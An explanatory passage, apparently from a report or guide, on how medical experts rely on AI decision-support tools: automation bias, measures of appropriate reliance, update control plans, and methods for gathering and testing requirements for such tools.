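The new version passed easily, but it was not significantly better. It found three more of the 83 patients with the disease and gave three fewer false alarms among the other 217. A ten-point limit is generous for a tool that starts with a sensitivity of 41%. It is also important to compare each update with the version the FDA originally authorised, as the researchers did here. If makers compared each version only with the previous one, three updates that each lost five points could all pass, even though sensitivity had fallen by 15 points in total.

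Fibresolve's maker trained the added part of the updated model on the same group of patients as the first version, not on doctors' corrections. The update therefore shows how a company can change a regulated model in a controlled way, but not how much the model could learn from its users.

Few AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), an agreed route for updates. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies apparently counted different sets of devices.

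Of the 43 plans, 74% described how the maker would notify users of a change. Most of these relied on revised labelling or instructions for use (70%), while 33% included a notice in the software and 30% a direct message. A radiologist who has reported the same false alarm for months is more likely to see a notice on the screen than a new paragraph in the instructions.

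## Whether experts rely on the tool when it is right and reject it when it is wrong

Even a good tool's value to an expert depends on what happens when they disagree. Ideally, the expert accepts the tool's answer when it is right and keeps their own when it is wrong. Physicians tend to think they would reject a wrong answer. The review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (2025) found 18 studies in which 64–86% of respondents agreed that physicians who disagree with an AI would follow their own judgement or consult a senior colleague. Experiments that record what experts do are less reassuring.

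### What agreement rates and trust ratings miss

An agreement rate includes cases in which the expert would have given the same answer without the tool. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience to judge 24 skin lesions. They rated each lesion on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers had set the AI to be right on 19 of the 24 lesions. They told the dermatologists that it was about 80% accurate, but not which answers were wrong.

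In 67% of the 5,352 cases, the dermatologist's final answer and the AI's were either both right or both wrong. But in 94% of those cases, this was already true before the dermatologist saw the advice. A hospital that knew only the 67% figure could easily conclude that its doctors relied heavily on the AI. Yet the dermatologist's answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 4% of cases. Counting how often experts change their answers avoids this problem, but it does not show whether the changes were improvements.

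Trust questionnaires have a different weakness. Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI corrected more of their mistakes when it was right but also gave up more right answers when it was wrong, so they relied on it more, with no sign that they better judged when to rely on it. Reported trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's advice. For corrected mistakes, the paper reports 24.1%, but its test result implies about 6%. Raees and Papangelis add that people may trust a system because it tends to agree with them.

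### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that Schemmer and others introduced in 2023. Both require the expert's answer before the advice, the expert's answer after it, and the correct answer.

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

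In an earlier example from the invented office, a caseworker and the tool disagreed on 100 files. The tool was right on 60 and the caseworker on 40. She kept her own answer on 30 files and was right on 20. She therefore accepted the tool's answer on 50 of the 60 files where it was right, a relative AI reliance of 83%. She kept her own answer on 20 of the 40 files where she was right, a relative self-reliance of 50%.

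A caseworker can score 100% on one measure and 0% on the other by always accepting the tool's answer or never accepting it. If she is as likely to switch to the tool's answer when it is wrong as when it is right, her two scores add up to 100%. Only a higher total, such as the 133% here, shows that she can tell good advice from bad.

For the dermatologists, the relevant cases were these:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases |
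|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |

When the dermatologists were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (relative AI reliance of 10%). When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (relative self-reliance of 86%). The main failure was under-reliance, because they left 1,245 mistakes uncorrected after seeing the AI's right answer. Their accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 65%, when copying the AI would have given them 79%. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but not their own, so they may not have realised how much they could gain from its advice.

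The 86% may not reflect good judgement, because anyone who rarely changes an answer will score highly on this measure. Dermatologists gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 14% of the cases where they could have done so, and corrected a wrong one after right advice in only 10%.

Part of this may come from the scoring. Küper and colleagues counted any answer from 41 to 60 as wrong, so a small move could spoil a right answer, while correcting a wrong one often required a larger move. They also calculated the *weight of advice*, which is the share of the distance between the first answer and the advice that a person moves:

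weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A dermatologist who starts at 70, sees the tool's rating of 83 and settles on 75 has moved 5 of the 13 points toward the tool's rating, which is a weight of advice of 0.38. The average weight was only about 0.1. By this measure, dermatologists relied slightly more on right advice than on wrong advice.

The AI's ratings also gave dermatologists little help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The ratings were placed at random between 15 and 25 points from the end of the scale, so wrong answers looked as confident as right ones. Dermatologists might do better with calibrated scores.

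Under-reliance may also explain why an ordinary language model did little to improve physicians' diagnoses in a 2024 trial. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone did much better. But some physicians may have asked the model unhelpful questions. The trial also did not record a first and a revised answer for each case, so nobody can calculate the two measures.

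### Right answers abandoned for wrong advice

Other experts have relied on the tool when it was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then do so again two weeks later with an AI's predictions on the screen. The AI generally improved their performance, but in about 7% of consultations the experts replaced a correct estimate with an incorrect one after wrong advice. The researchers call this the automation bias rate and cite rates of 6–11% from earlier studies in other medical fields.

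Such rates are hard to compare because they depend on the denominator. The dermatologists abandoned 82 right answers, which is 1.5% of all their cases but 14% of the cases in which they were right and the AI was wrong. The two-week gap kept the pathologists from simply remembering their first estimates, but people who repeat an estimate may give a different number even without advice. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many of the reversals were ordinary inconsistency.

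Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the pathologist's own first estimate. They interpret this as *anchoring*, the tendency to give too much weight to information one has been shown. But giving the two equal weight can be sensible. If a pathologist estimates 30%, the AI predicts 50% and the true value is 40%, the average is exactly right. Averaging makes the estimate worse when the pathologist is close to the truth and the AI is far from it.

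The AI in the pathology study made occasional mistakes. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether physicians would notice an AI that was increasingly malfunctioning. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions said the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers made its recommendations steadily worse over four blocks of ten recordings.

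| Block | AI accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 0% |

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of the participants also classified each recording before they saw the recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly, so the later recordings were not much harder. From the second block on, participants did worse with the AI than without it.

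In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, so participants could have scored 100% by always choosing the opposite. They still chose the AI's answer 42% of the time. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed the decline. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong.

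A real fault might be less extreme. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and its visual display as an extra warning sign, which may have confused participants. But accuracy with the AI was already below unassisted accuracy in the second and third blocks.

The participants listened to the recordings without finding out which ones were truly abnormal. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) casts doubt on whether knowing this would have helped them. In that study, physicians considered an invented treatment for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the treatment and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the treatment and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

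The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the treatment, so the treatment was useless. At the end, physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

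| | Share treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective treatment, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective treatment, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless treatment, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless treatment, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

A typical physician gave the effective treatment to about 27 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom 19 recovered, and to about 17 others, of whom 12 recovered. The recovery rates were nearly the same, but physicians still rated the treatment as more effective for the first group. Many patients without that label also missed out on a treatment that would have helped them.

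Physicians chose to leave only about seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show clearly that patients recovered just as often without the useless treatment. The small number untreated does not explain their rating for the other group, in which they left about 19 patients untreated and saw about 13 recover.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, knew nothing about the patients apart from the label, and usually work with validated classifications. But this justifies the treatment decisions better than it justifies the ratings, which asked about what the physicians had seen. It is also unclear whether AI contributed to the effect. In an earlier study by the same researchers, lay people made the same mistakes with labels not presented as AI-based. Among the physicians in the first experiment,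 neither their attitude to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the treatment.

### What makes experts rely more or less

Inexperienced experts are more likely to follow wrong advice, although the size of the difference varies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

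In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with a percentage risk of cancer. A language model wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked them and decided on the correct answers. Each resident saw some cases with a suitable estimate and others with a misleading one, then recommended what to do next.

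In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (2020), a study of liver cancer, pathologists seemed to rely more on the model when a tumour was hard to classify.

| Experts and cases | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | 81.3% | 24.8% |
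| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage residents, written cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents, written cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Pathologists, easier tumours | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Pathologists, harder tumours | 94.7% | 31.0% |

The advanced residents lost almost no accuracy, while very experienced radiologists lost more than a third of theirs. This may be because the residents read written descriptions of the findings and did not have to find anything on an image, and because each misleading estimate differed from the suitable one by at least 33 percentage points. A trained reader could notice that a 10% risk did not fit a description of a malignant tumour. The advanced residents did notice, as their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was suitable and 1 when it was misleading. For early-stage residents, it fell only from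 4 to 3. With ten residents in each group, the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

Experience can also make experts ignore good advice. In Küper and colleagues' study, the more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and those with more than five years' experience gained about as little from it as their junior colleagues. An office could therefore have some staff who accept too many wrong flags and others who dismiss too many right ones.

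The liver-cancer figures probably exaggerate how much wrong advice reduced the pathologists' accuracy. Without help, the pathologists were right on 76% of the harder tumours, but that average includes tumours the model got right. The tumours it got wrong may also be more difficult for people, so the pathologists might have scored below 76% on them even without the advice. Still, a fall to 31% is too large to dismiss, and experts most want help with difficult cases.

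Research on time pressure is less consistent. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists gave the AI's prediction more weight when they were under time pressure. They abandoned correct estimates no more often than they did without it, but when they did, their final estimates were further from the truth. The AI also reduced the overall harm that time pressure did to their performance, so removing it from a busy laboratory could make results worse. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it had the opposite effect. Someone in a hurry might accept a suggestion to save effort, or ignore it to save the time needed to read it.

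Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, perhaps because seeing a number similar to their own reassured them. This is only an association, so it may also be that people already inclined to accept the prediction felt surer of the result.

A tool's first few answers may shape how much people rely on it later. Dratsch and colleagues made their system's first ten suggestions correct so that it would seem credible, but they had no comparison group that saw early mistakes, so their results do not show how much this mattered. Raees and Papangelis list one study in which a poor first impression led to less appropriate reliance. But *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which the order of right and wrong suggestions did not affect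 whether physicians accepted later ones.

If first impressions matter, most will be too favourable. The office's tool is wrong on 60 of 1,000 files, so a new caseworker who starts with ten random files has a 54% chance of seeing no mistakes. If there are mistakes in her first ten files, she may not recognise them, because the outcome of a case can take months to emerge or never become known.

### Requiring a first judgement

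In the interviews for *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022), a large proportion of physicians preferred to make their own assessment first and then use the system's recommendation to question that assessment. Researchers call requiring people to decide before they see the AI's answer a form of *cognitive forcing*, because it makes them think about the case instead of just accepting a suggestion. In the best-known support for cognitive forcing, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that it can reduce over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, but 20 of the 22 studies in their review used lay people, who may have had no settled way of doing the task.

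The heart-sound experiment found no evidence that requiring a first judgement helped participants. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned 24 participants to classify each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, and 24 to see the recommendation first. They expected the first group to reject more wrong advice. In the last block, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group, but results varied so much within each group that this gap could be due to chance.

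One possible explanation is that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. The group that judged first became less confident in its unaided answers as the AI got worse, although those answers remained about as accurate. The researchers suggest that participants may have blamed themselves for the growing number of disagreements because of the 96% accuracy figure.

Forming a judgement first also gives the expert an opinion, but it does not show whether that opinion or the tool's is better when the two conflict. It should help most when a wrong suggestion is easy to recognise after a moment's thought. A faint heart murmur may remain doubtful however long the expert listens, and the expert then has good reason to believe a system with a reported accuracy of 96%.

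The two measures of reliance need a first answer, and almost all the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collected one before showing the advice, so their results describe people who had already committed to an answer. Caseworkers may behave differently when the flag appears before they have read the file. Rosbach and colleagues held separate sessions with and without the tool, which is closer to normal use but adds the ordinary inconsistency described above.

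### Telling experts where the tool is weak

If an expert cannot tell from a case whether the advice is right, information about the tool's past mistakes might help. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of information in an experiment with 272 members of the public. Participants judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, with help from a model that was right 80% of the time. They learned the correct answer after each decision.

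The researchers trained a second model to predict when the first would be wrong. This second model was a decision tree, which sorts people into groups using a series of simple questions about features such as age or education. The screen could then show, for each person, how accurate the first model had been for similar people.

| Information shown | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
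| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Answer and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and they also did slightly better than the model alone. The two groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that information about similar cases helps more than an ordinary confidence score. A caseworker may still find "right on 60% of files like this one" easier to use, because she can ask what makes the files similar.

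Telling participants the model's overall accuracy made them more likely to follow it but did not significantly improve their results. The odds that they would follow it rose by about a third both when it was right and when it was wrong, although the increase when it was wrong was not statistically significant. Like trust, a general accuracy figure seems to increase reliance whether the model is right or wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about the validation figures that some doctors want.

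Information about weaknesses can mislead people too. The model was wrong about eight of the 40 people. Behzad and colleagues chose four of these cases because the model's confidence score and its accuracy for similar people were both low, and the other four because both were misleadingly high. Participants who saw either figure followed the model less often in the first four cases, and more often in the other four, than participants who saw only its answer. The decision tree was only 66% accurate at predicting the model's mistakes. In the office, a list of known weaknesses would help caseworkers catch familiar errors but might make them less alert to new ones.

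### Practice with errors and performance reports

Experts might remember a tool's weaknesses better after practicing on cases where it fails than after reading a list of them. *Do as AI say* (2021), a study of how physicians respond to advice, proposes, as an idea for further research, a calibration phase in which new users work through selected cases that show the system's strengths and weaknesses. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) found that young pathologists were the most prone to over-reliance, so it recommends teaching them early about the limits of AI.

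The evidence that practice works is weak. The 2010 review of automation bias concluded that training cannot prevent it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a warning and feedback led people to reject more of an overconfident AI's answers, both right and wrong. Practice made up mostly of errors could have the same effect. A better session for the office would mix right and wrong outputs, explain what the wrong ones have in common, and tell caseworkers how often such errors occur in normal use. A caseworker who has seen the tool fail on files without free text should become more careful with those files but stay as willing to accept well-supported flags on others.

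Even well-trained experts see only their own cases, one at a time. In Vinas and colleagues' experiments, the physicians had to keep track of 60 patients from memory. A small table of recovery rates for each label, with and without treatment, would have shown them the evidence. The researchers did not test such a table, so it is unclear whether physicians would have believed it over the labels.

Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to notice that a system has deteriorated, because they can monitor many cases at once. Software could do this without knowing the right answers, by counting how often a user's first answer differs from the AI's. In their experiment, a participant who was right on 80% of recordings without help, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, would have disagreed with it on about three of the ten recordings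 in the first block and eight in the last. Software could have raised an alarm based on that increase, whereas most participants did not raise one.

In the invented office, the caseworker and the tool normally disagree on 100 of 1,000 files. If a database fault made the tool wrong on another 100 files that she judges correctly, the disagreements would double. The office could notice this by having her judge a random sample of 100 files a month before seeing the tool's output, because the expected number of disagreements in the sample would rise from 10 to 20. Someone would still have to read those files to find out whether the tool or the caseworker had got worse.

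## How to find out what experts need

The team designing a tool for the invented office can learn more by combining several methods than by only asking the caseworkers what they want. It can start by studying how the caseworkers work now and end by testing a prototype that makes mistakes. If only asked, the caseworkers would probably request reasons, a confidence score and the final say, as other practitioners have. A developer couldn't tell from those answers what to build or how to check that it helps.

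In *C-XAI*, a doctoral thesis on designing explanations for AI tools, Naiseh (2021) recommends recruiting users who differ in role, experience, knowledge of AI and curiosity. Caseworkers with no interest in how a tool works are unlikely to volunteer for a study of explanations, but they will have to use the explanations too.

### Watching the work and asking about hard cases

An observer sits with caseworkers and notes which records they open and in what order, whom they phone, and when they stop reading. This can reveal habits that caseworkers wouldn't think to mention in an interview. For example, they may check every surname against a second database because they know the contact history sometimes mixes up families. A tool that uses the contact history without this check would repeat the mix-ups.

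Observation doesn't show what a caseworker is thinking, and a few days of it may include none of the rare cases where a tool would matter most. People may also work more carefully when someone is watching.

Interviews about past cases can fill some of these gaps. People find it easier to talk about a real file that nearly went wrong than to imagine what an AI tool should do. In the critical decision method, an interviewer goes through one such case with a caseworker several times. The caseworker tells the story and puts the events on a timeline. The interviewer then asks what she noticed at each decision, what else she considered, and what she would have done if a key fact had been different. If a teacher's phone call changed her mind, the team has found information that the tool lacks and a situation in which she may need to override it.

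These accounts depend on memory, and a decision can seem more obvious once people know how the case ended. Mistakes that nobody discovered will not come up. The team should therefore compare each account with the case file where it can.

### Question lists for explanations

"I want to know why" can mean several things. To separate these meanings, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, listed questions that users might ask about an AI system. They interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists who worked on AI products at IBM, showed them the list, and extended it afterward.

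Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned this idea into a procedure. The team collects users' questions, looks up which explanation techniques can answer them, designs the screen, and evaluates it against the same questions. The paper demonstrates this with a tool that predicts adverse events in health care. In the office, the procedure might give these results:

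| Caseworker's question | Possible answer on the screen |
|---|---|
| Why did the tool flag this family? | The facts that raised the score most |
| Why did it not flag the other family? | The facts that differ between the two files |
| What would have changed the result? | "With one earlier contact instead of three, there would be no flag" |
| How often is it right about files like this? | Its accuracy on similar past files |

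This keeps developers from choosing an explanation just because they already have software that produces it. However, *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) points out that the original interviews relied on the designers' past experience of user needs and did not involve using an AI system. It found only a few later studies that used the list to investigate what users need, one of which surveyed 20 users of a bird-identification app.

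A list can also lead people to ask for things they would not otherwise have wanted. If an interviewer reads out ten questions and asks which ones matter, a caseworker may choose eight just to be polite. The team should ask for her own questions first, ideally with a real file in front of her, and then use the list to look for gaps.

### Sketches, hidden operators and faulty prototypes

In co-design, users and designers sketch the screen together. A paper sketch is easy to change, so a caseworker can move the flag below her own notes or cross out a percentage she does not understand. Naiseh held two co-design sessions with eight participants to find ways to get people to read explanations and interpret them correctly. One resulting principle was friction, which means deliberately slowing users down so that they think. Friction conflicts with the common wish for little extra work, and a sketch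 cannot show how caseworkers would react to the delay on their fortieth file of the day.

A *Wizard of Oz* test comes closer to real use. Participants work with what appears to be a finished tool, while a hidden person produces its outputs. Before anyone has trained a model, the team can find out when caseworkers consult the tool and how they word their questions. But the hidden person understands context and makes human mistakes. For more realistic results, that person can follow a script that includes the errors developers expect from the model, such as one wrong flag in three. Afterwards, the team should tell participants that a person produced the outputs.

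The team can ask participants to think aloud while they use a prototype that makes mistakes. Naiseh gave 16 doctors and pharmacists from three UK hospitals a mock-up of a tool that recommends confirming or rejecting prescriptions. Each participant worked through ten invented cases, two for each of five kinds of explanation, with one right and one wrong recommendation in each pair. He introduced the study as research into how practitioners use AI tools and told participants its full purpose only at the end, to avoid drawing special attention to the explanations.

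Participants applied the explanation in 46% of the 160 cases and skipped or misapplied it in the rest. One was told that the tool would have accepted the prescription if the patient had been 50, and skipped this explanation because nobody can change a patient's age. Another thought 44% certainty was good. Some looked only for evidence that supported their first impression. Others said in the follow-up interview that they understood how the AI worked, but could not answer detailed questions about it.

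If researchers had only interviewed these last participants, they might have recorded them as satisfied users. It is therefore better to ask people to explain a recommendation in their own words, or to find a fault in an explanation, than to ask whether they understand it. Thinking aloud has limits too, because people don't say everything they think. Naiseh's participants also could not consult a colleague or meet the patient, as they normally might.

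### From notes to requirements

A single sentence in the team's notes from the sessions may contain a complaint, a wish and a proposed solution. Readers code the notes by labeling each statement, for example "wants reasons" or "wants less reading". At least two people should do this separately, because a label that only one of them would apply may reflect that person's expectations.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

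kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders read the same 100 statements and mark those that ask for reasons and those that ask for a confidence score.

| | Asks for reasons | Asks for a confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark it | 40 | 5 |
| Only the first coder marks it | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second coder marks it | 10 | 5 |
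| Neither marks it | 40 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each coder marks half of the statements as asking for reasons. By chance, both would mark 25% and both would leave 25% unmarked, so they would agree on 50%. For confidence scores, chance agreement is much higher because each coder leaves 90% of the statements unmarked. Observed agreement is 90%, even though the coders agree on only five of the 15 statements that at least one of them marked. Fleiss' kappa, the version used in the study of criminal investigators, also works with more than two coders and gives the same values here.

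Coders can agree on how to read the notes, and so get a high kappa, but still misunderstand the caseworkers. Two software engineers might both take "I want to see everything" as a request for more data on the screen, when the caseworker wanted access to unflagged files. Coders from different professions are less likely to share such a mistake, and the team can also check the finished list with caseworkers.

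The next step is to merge duplicates. "Tell me when you're guessing" and "mark the doubtful ones" express the same requirement. "Show me a percentage" may be different, because it proposes a solution and the caseworker may want it for another reason. A useful rule is to merge two statements only if the same test could show whether the tool satisfies both. The merged requirement should include each statement's original wording and who said it, so that nobody later mistakes one person's wish for a general demand.

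Some conflicts disappear once the team asks what each request is for. If a manager wants a reason for every override and caseworkers want to override with one click, a short menu of common reasons might satisfy both. Other conflicts involve a real trade-off. Raising the threshold in the earlier example would remove 30 flags and save caseworkers ten hours a month, which managers would also welcome. It would spare 20 families a needless review, but ten others would go without the help they need.

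A vote among caseworkers can't settle this, because families bear most of the consequences. Someone responsible for both kinds of error should hear from former clients or an organisation that represents them, then decide and record the reasons. The people affected are easy to leave out. Naiseh's method, for example, gives roles to users, a system analyst, AI experts, designers, an expert in the field and a psychologist, but not to patients or managers.

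### Two published frameworks

Published frameworks can help a team notice what its interviews have missed. Feedback and user control are the areas most likely to be overlooked, according to a survey of 29 people who work on AI software. *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023) reports that six of the 29 did not consider these areas when setting requirements, compared with four for explanations and none for data. The most common difficulty, which 17 people selected, was that an AI model's capabilities and limits are unclear. More than half of the respondents were researchers and only three had worked in requirements roles, so the survey may not represent the industry well.

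A second paper by Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, *Requirements Engineering Framework for Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Software Systems* (2023), offers a catalogue of questions based largely on guidelines from Google, Microsoft and Apple. The questions cover six areas: user needs, the model, data, feedback and control, explanations and trust, and errors.

The catalogue's questions about feedback cover how the team will review it, what it will change in the model, and whether users can decline to give it. Its questions about control cover when users need it, how much they should have, and whether they can dismiss an output. For explanations, the team decides whether to show confidence as a number, a category, a chart or a list of alternatives, and when to leave it out because it could mislead or distract. The catalogue also includes questions about conflicts with other requirements,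 but no procedure for resolving them.

These questions are sensible, but there is little evidence that they lead to better tools. Ahmad and colleagues tried the framework on one project, software that sharpens 360-degree videos for virtual reality. They held four sessions, about 11 hours in total, with the machine-learning expert who had built the software and later became a co-author. The sessions covered only user needs, the model and data, so the questions on feedback, control and explanations remained untested. The software also didn't support a human decision, because nobody could sharpen the videos by hand.

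The trial identified a gap in the original plan, which had not included viewers' opinions of picture quality. It also showed that a team cannot settle every requirement at the start. The expert learned only after training the model that it could handle no more than 20 frames per clip.

C-XAI, the method Naiseh developed in his thesis, focuses on explanations. He defines a trust calibration risk as an interface limitation that may prevent users from matching their trust to the AI's reliability. His worksheets list 11 such risks. Six can lead users to skip an explanation, for example because it is too complex or repeats what they already know. The other five can lead users to misapply an explanation, such as by reading only what supports their view or overestimating how well they understand it.

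The team first establishes which decisions the tool supports and what users need explained. It then checks whether each explanation technique has properties that could create one of the 11 risks, chooses ways to reduce those risks, and tests the result with users. In Naiseh's trial, participants examined LIME's estimates of each feature's influence and expected doctors to misread the numbers. They suggested replacing a contribution of 0.75 with "high" and highlighting only contributions above 30%.

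Six specialists reviewed the C-XAI method, and 14 people, including doctors, pharmacists, designers and psychologists, tried it in two groups. The groups found it useful, but they covered only one explanation technique and started from a list of user needs a company had already drawn up. Three practitioners then tested the new screen. They did not want to spend time on a tutorial before using the tool, so the designers moved the tutorial to a separate page. Naiseh did not test whether people make fewer mistakes with screens designed this way than with others, so the trial supports C-XAI more as an aid to discussion than as a way to improve decisions.

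### Turning a wish into a measurable requirement

Even a well-organised list may contain requirements that nobody can test, such as "the tool should be honest about uncertainty". Suppose a caseworker asks, as the criminal investigator did, for the tool to show when its output is uncertain. The team can turn this request into a testable requirement in four steps.

1. **Decision.** The caseworker has to decide which files to read in full and which outputs to accept after a quick look. She needs the warning before she makes this choice.
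2. **Behaviour.** The tool puts an "uncertain" mark on outputs that are more likely to be wrong, whether or not it has flagged the file.
3. **Criterion.** At least 80% of the tool's errors carry the mark, while at most 20% of all outputs do.
4. **Condition.** The tool meets the criterion on recent files from this office that the developers have not used, with the usual share of files that need action. It must also do so on files without free text, where it is known to be weak, and after every update.

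The tool makes 60 errors in 1,000 files, of which 40 are false flags and 20 are misses. To pass, it must mark at least 48 of these errors while marking no more than 200 outputs in total. Marking 200 outputs at random would catch about 12. If the tool marks 200 outputs and catches exactly 48 errors, the 800 unmarked outputs contain the other 12, an error rate of 1.5% compared with 6% across all outputs.

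However, the criterion has a loophole. The tool could mark all 120 flags, which include the 40 false ones, and 80 unflagged files that include eight misses. It would pass with exactly 48 errors among 200 marks, but the marks would not help the caseworker tell good flags from bad ones. The team should therefore set separate limits:

| | Errors that must carry the mark | Outputs that may carry it |
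|---|---|---|
| Flagged files | At least 32 of 40 | At most 60 of 120 |
| Unflagged files | At least 16 of 20 | At most 140 of 880 |

The limit on marks should depend on the time available. Reading 200 marked files takes about 67 hours. If the office has only the 40 hours it now spends on flagged files, the model should mark at most 12% of outputs, not 20%. If the developers find that the model cannot catch 80% of its errors within that limit, managers will have to provide more time, accept more errors or do without the tool. They should make this choice openly, since otherwise the developers may lower the target to whatever the model achieves.

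These figures describe the tool alone. A caseworker might ignore the marks, or become careless with unmarked files because she assumes they are safe. The requirement needs a second criterion, that caseworkers correct more errors overall with the marks than without them, and no fewer in the unmarked files.

The same steps work for the other demands. The numbers in the table are examples that an office would have to adapt.

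| Wish | Decision it serves | Behaviour | Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want the last word" | Whether to depart from the output | The caseworker can change any result before it takes effect | 95% of overrides take under 30 seconds, and more than half are right | Normal caseload, including unflagged files |
| "Show me why" | Whether to accept a flag without reading the whole file | The tool quotes passages and links to them in the file | Passages settle 60% of correct flags within two minutes, and caseworkers accept no more wrong flags than without them | Real files, including wrong flags with plausible passages |
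| "Learn from my corrections" | Whether reporting an error is worth the time | The tool stores the correction, and the team replies | 90% of reports get a reply within a month, and an error the team says it has fixed recurs at most half as often | New files, with no drop in the share of cases found |

Each criterion is needed because a system could easily provide what experts ask for without helping anyone. Fast overrides could be mostly wrong, persuasive passages could make false flags look sound, and an update could remove a familiar error by flagging fewer files.

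### What people prefer and what helps them

A team could give experts everything they ask for and still not improve their decisions. In another experiment for his thesis, Naiseh measured both what 41 medical practitioners thought of different explanations and what they decided. They checked prescriptions with the help of an AI's recommendations, some of which were wrong, and rated how understandable the AI was on a scale from 1 to 5.

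| Explanation shown | Rating | Right decisions | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 60% | 50% |
| Factors that matter most to the AI in general | 2.2 | 72% | 71% |
| Factors that mattered in this case | 2.4 | 71% | 70% |
| Similar past cases | 3.4 | 72% | 68% |
| Changes that would have altered the recommendation | 3.6 | 73% | 70% |

The practitioners found the last two kinds of explanation much clearer than the others, but their decisions were about equally good with all four. Each person made only two decisions with each kind, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

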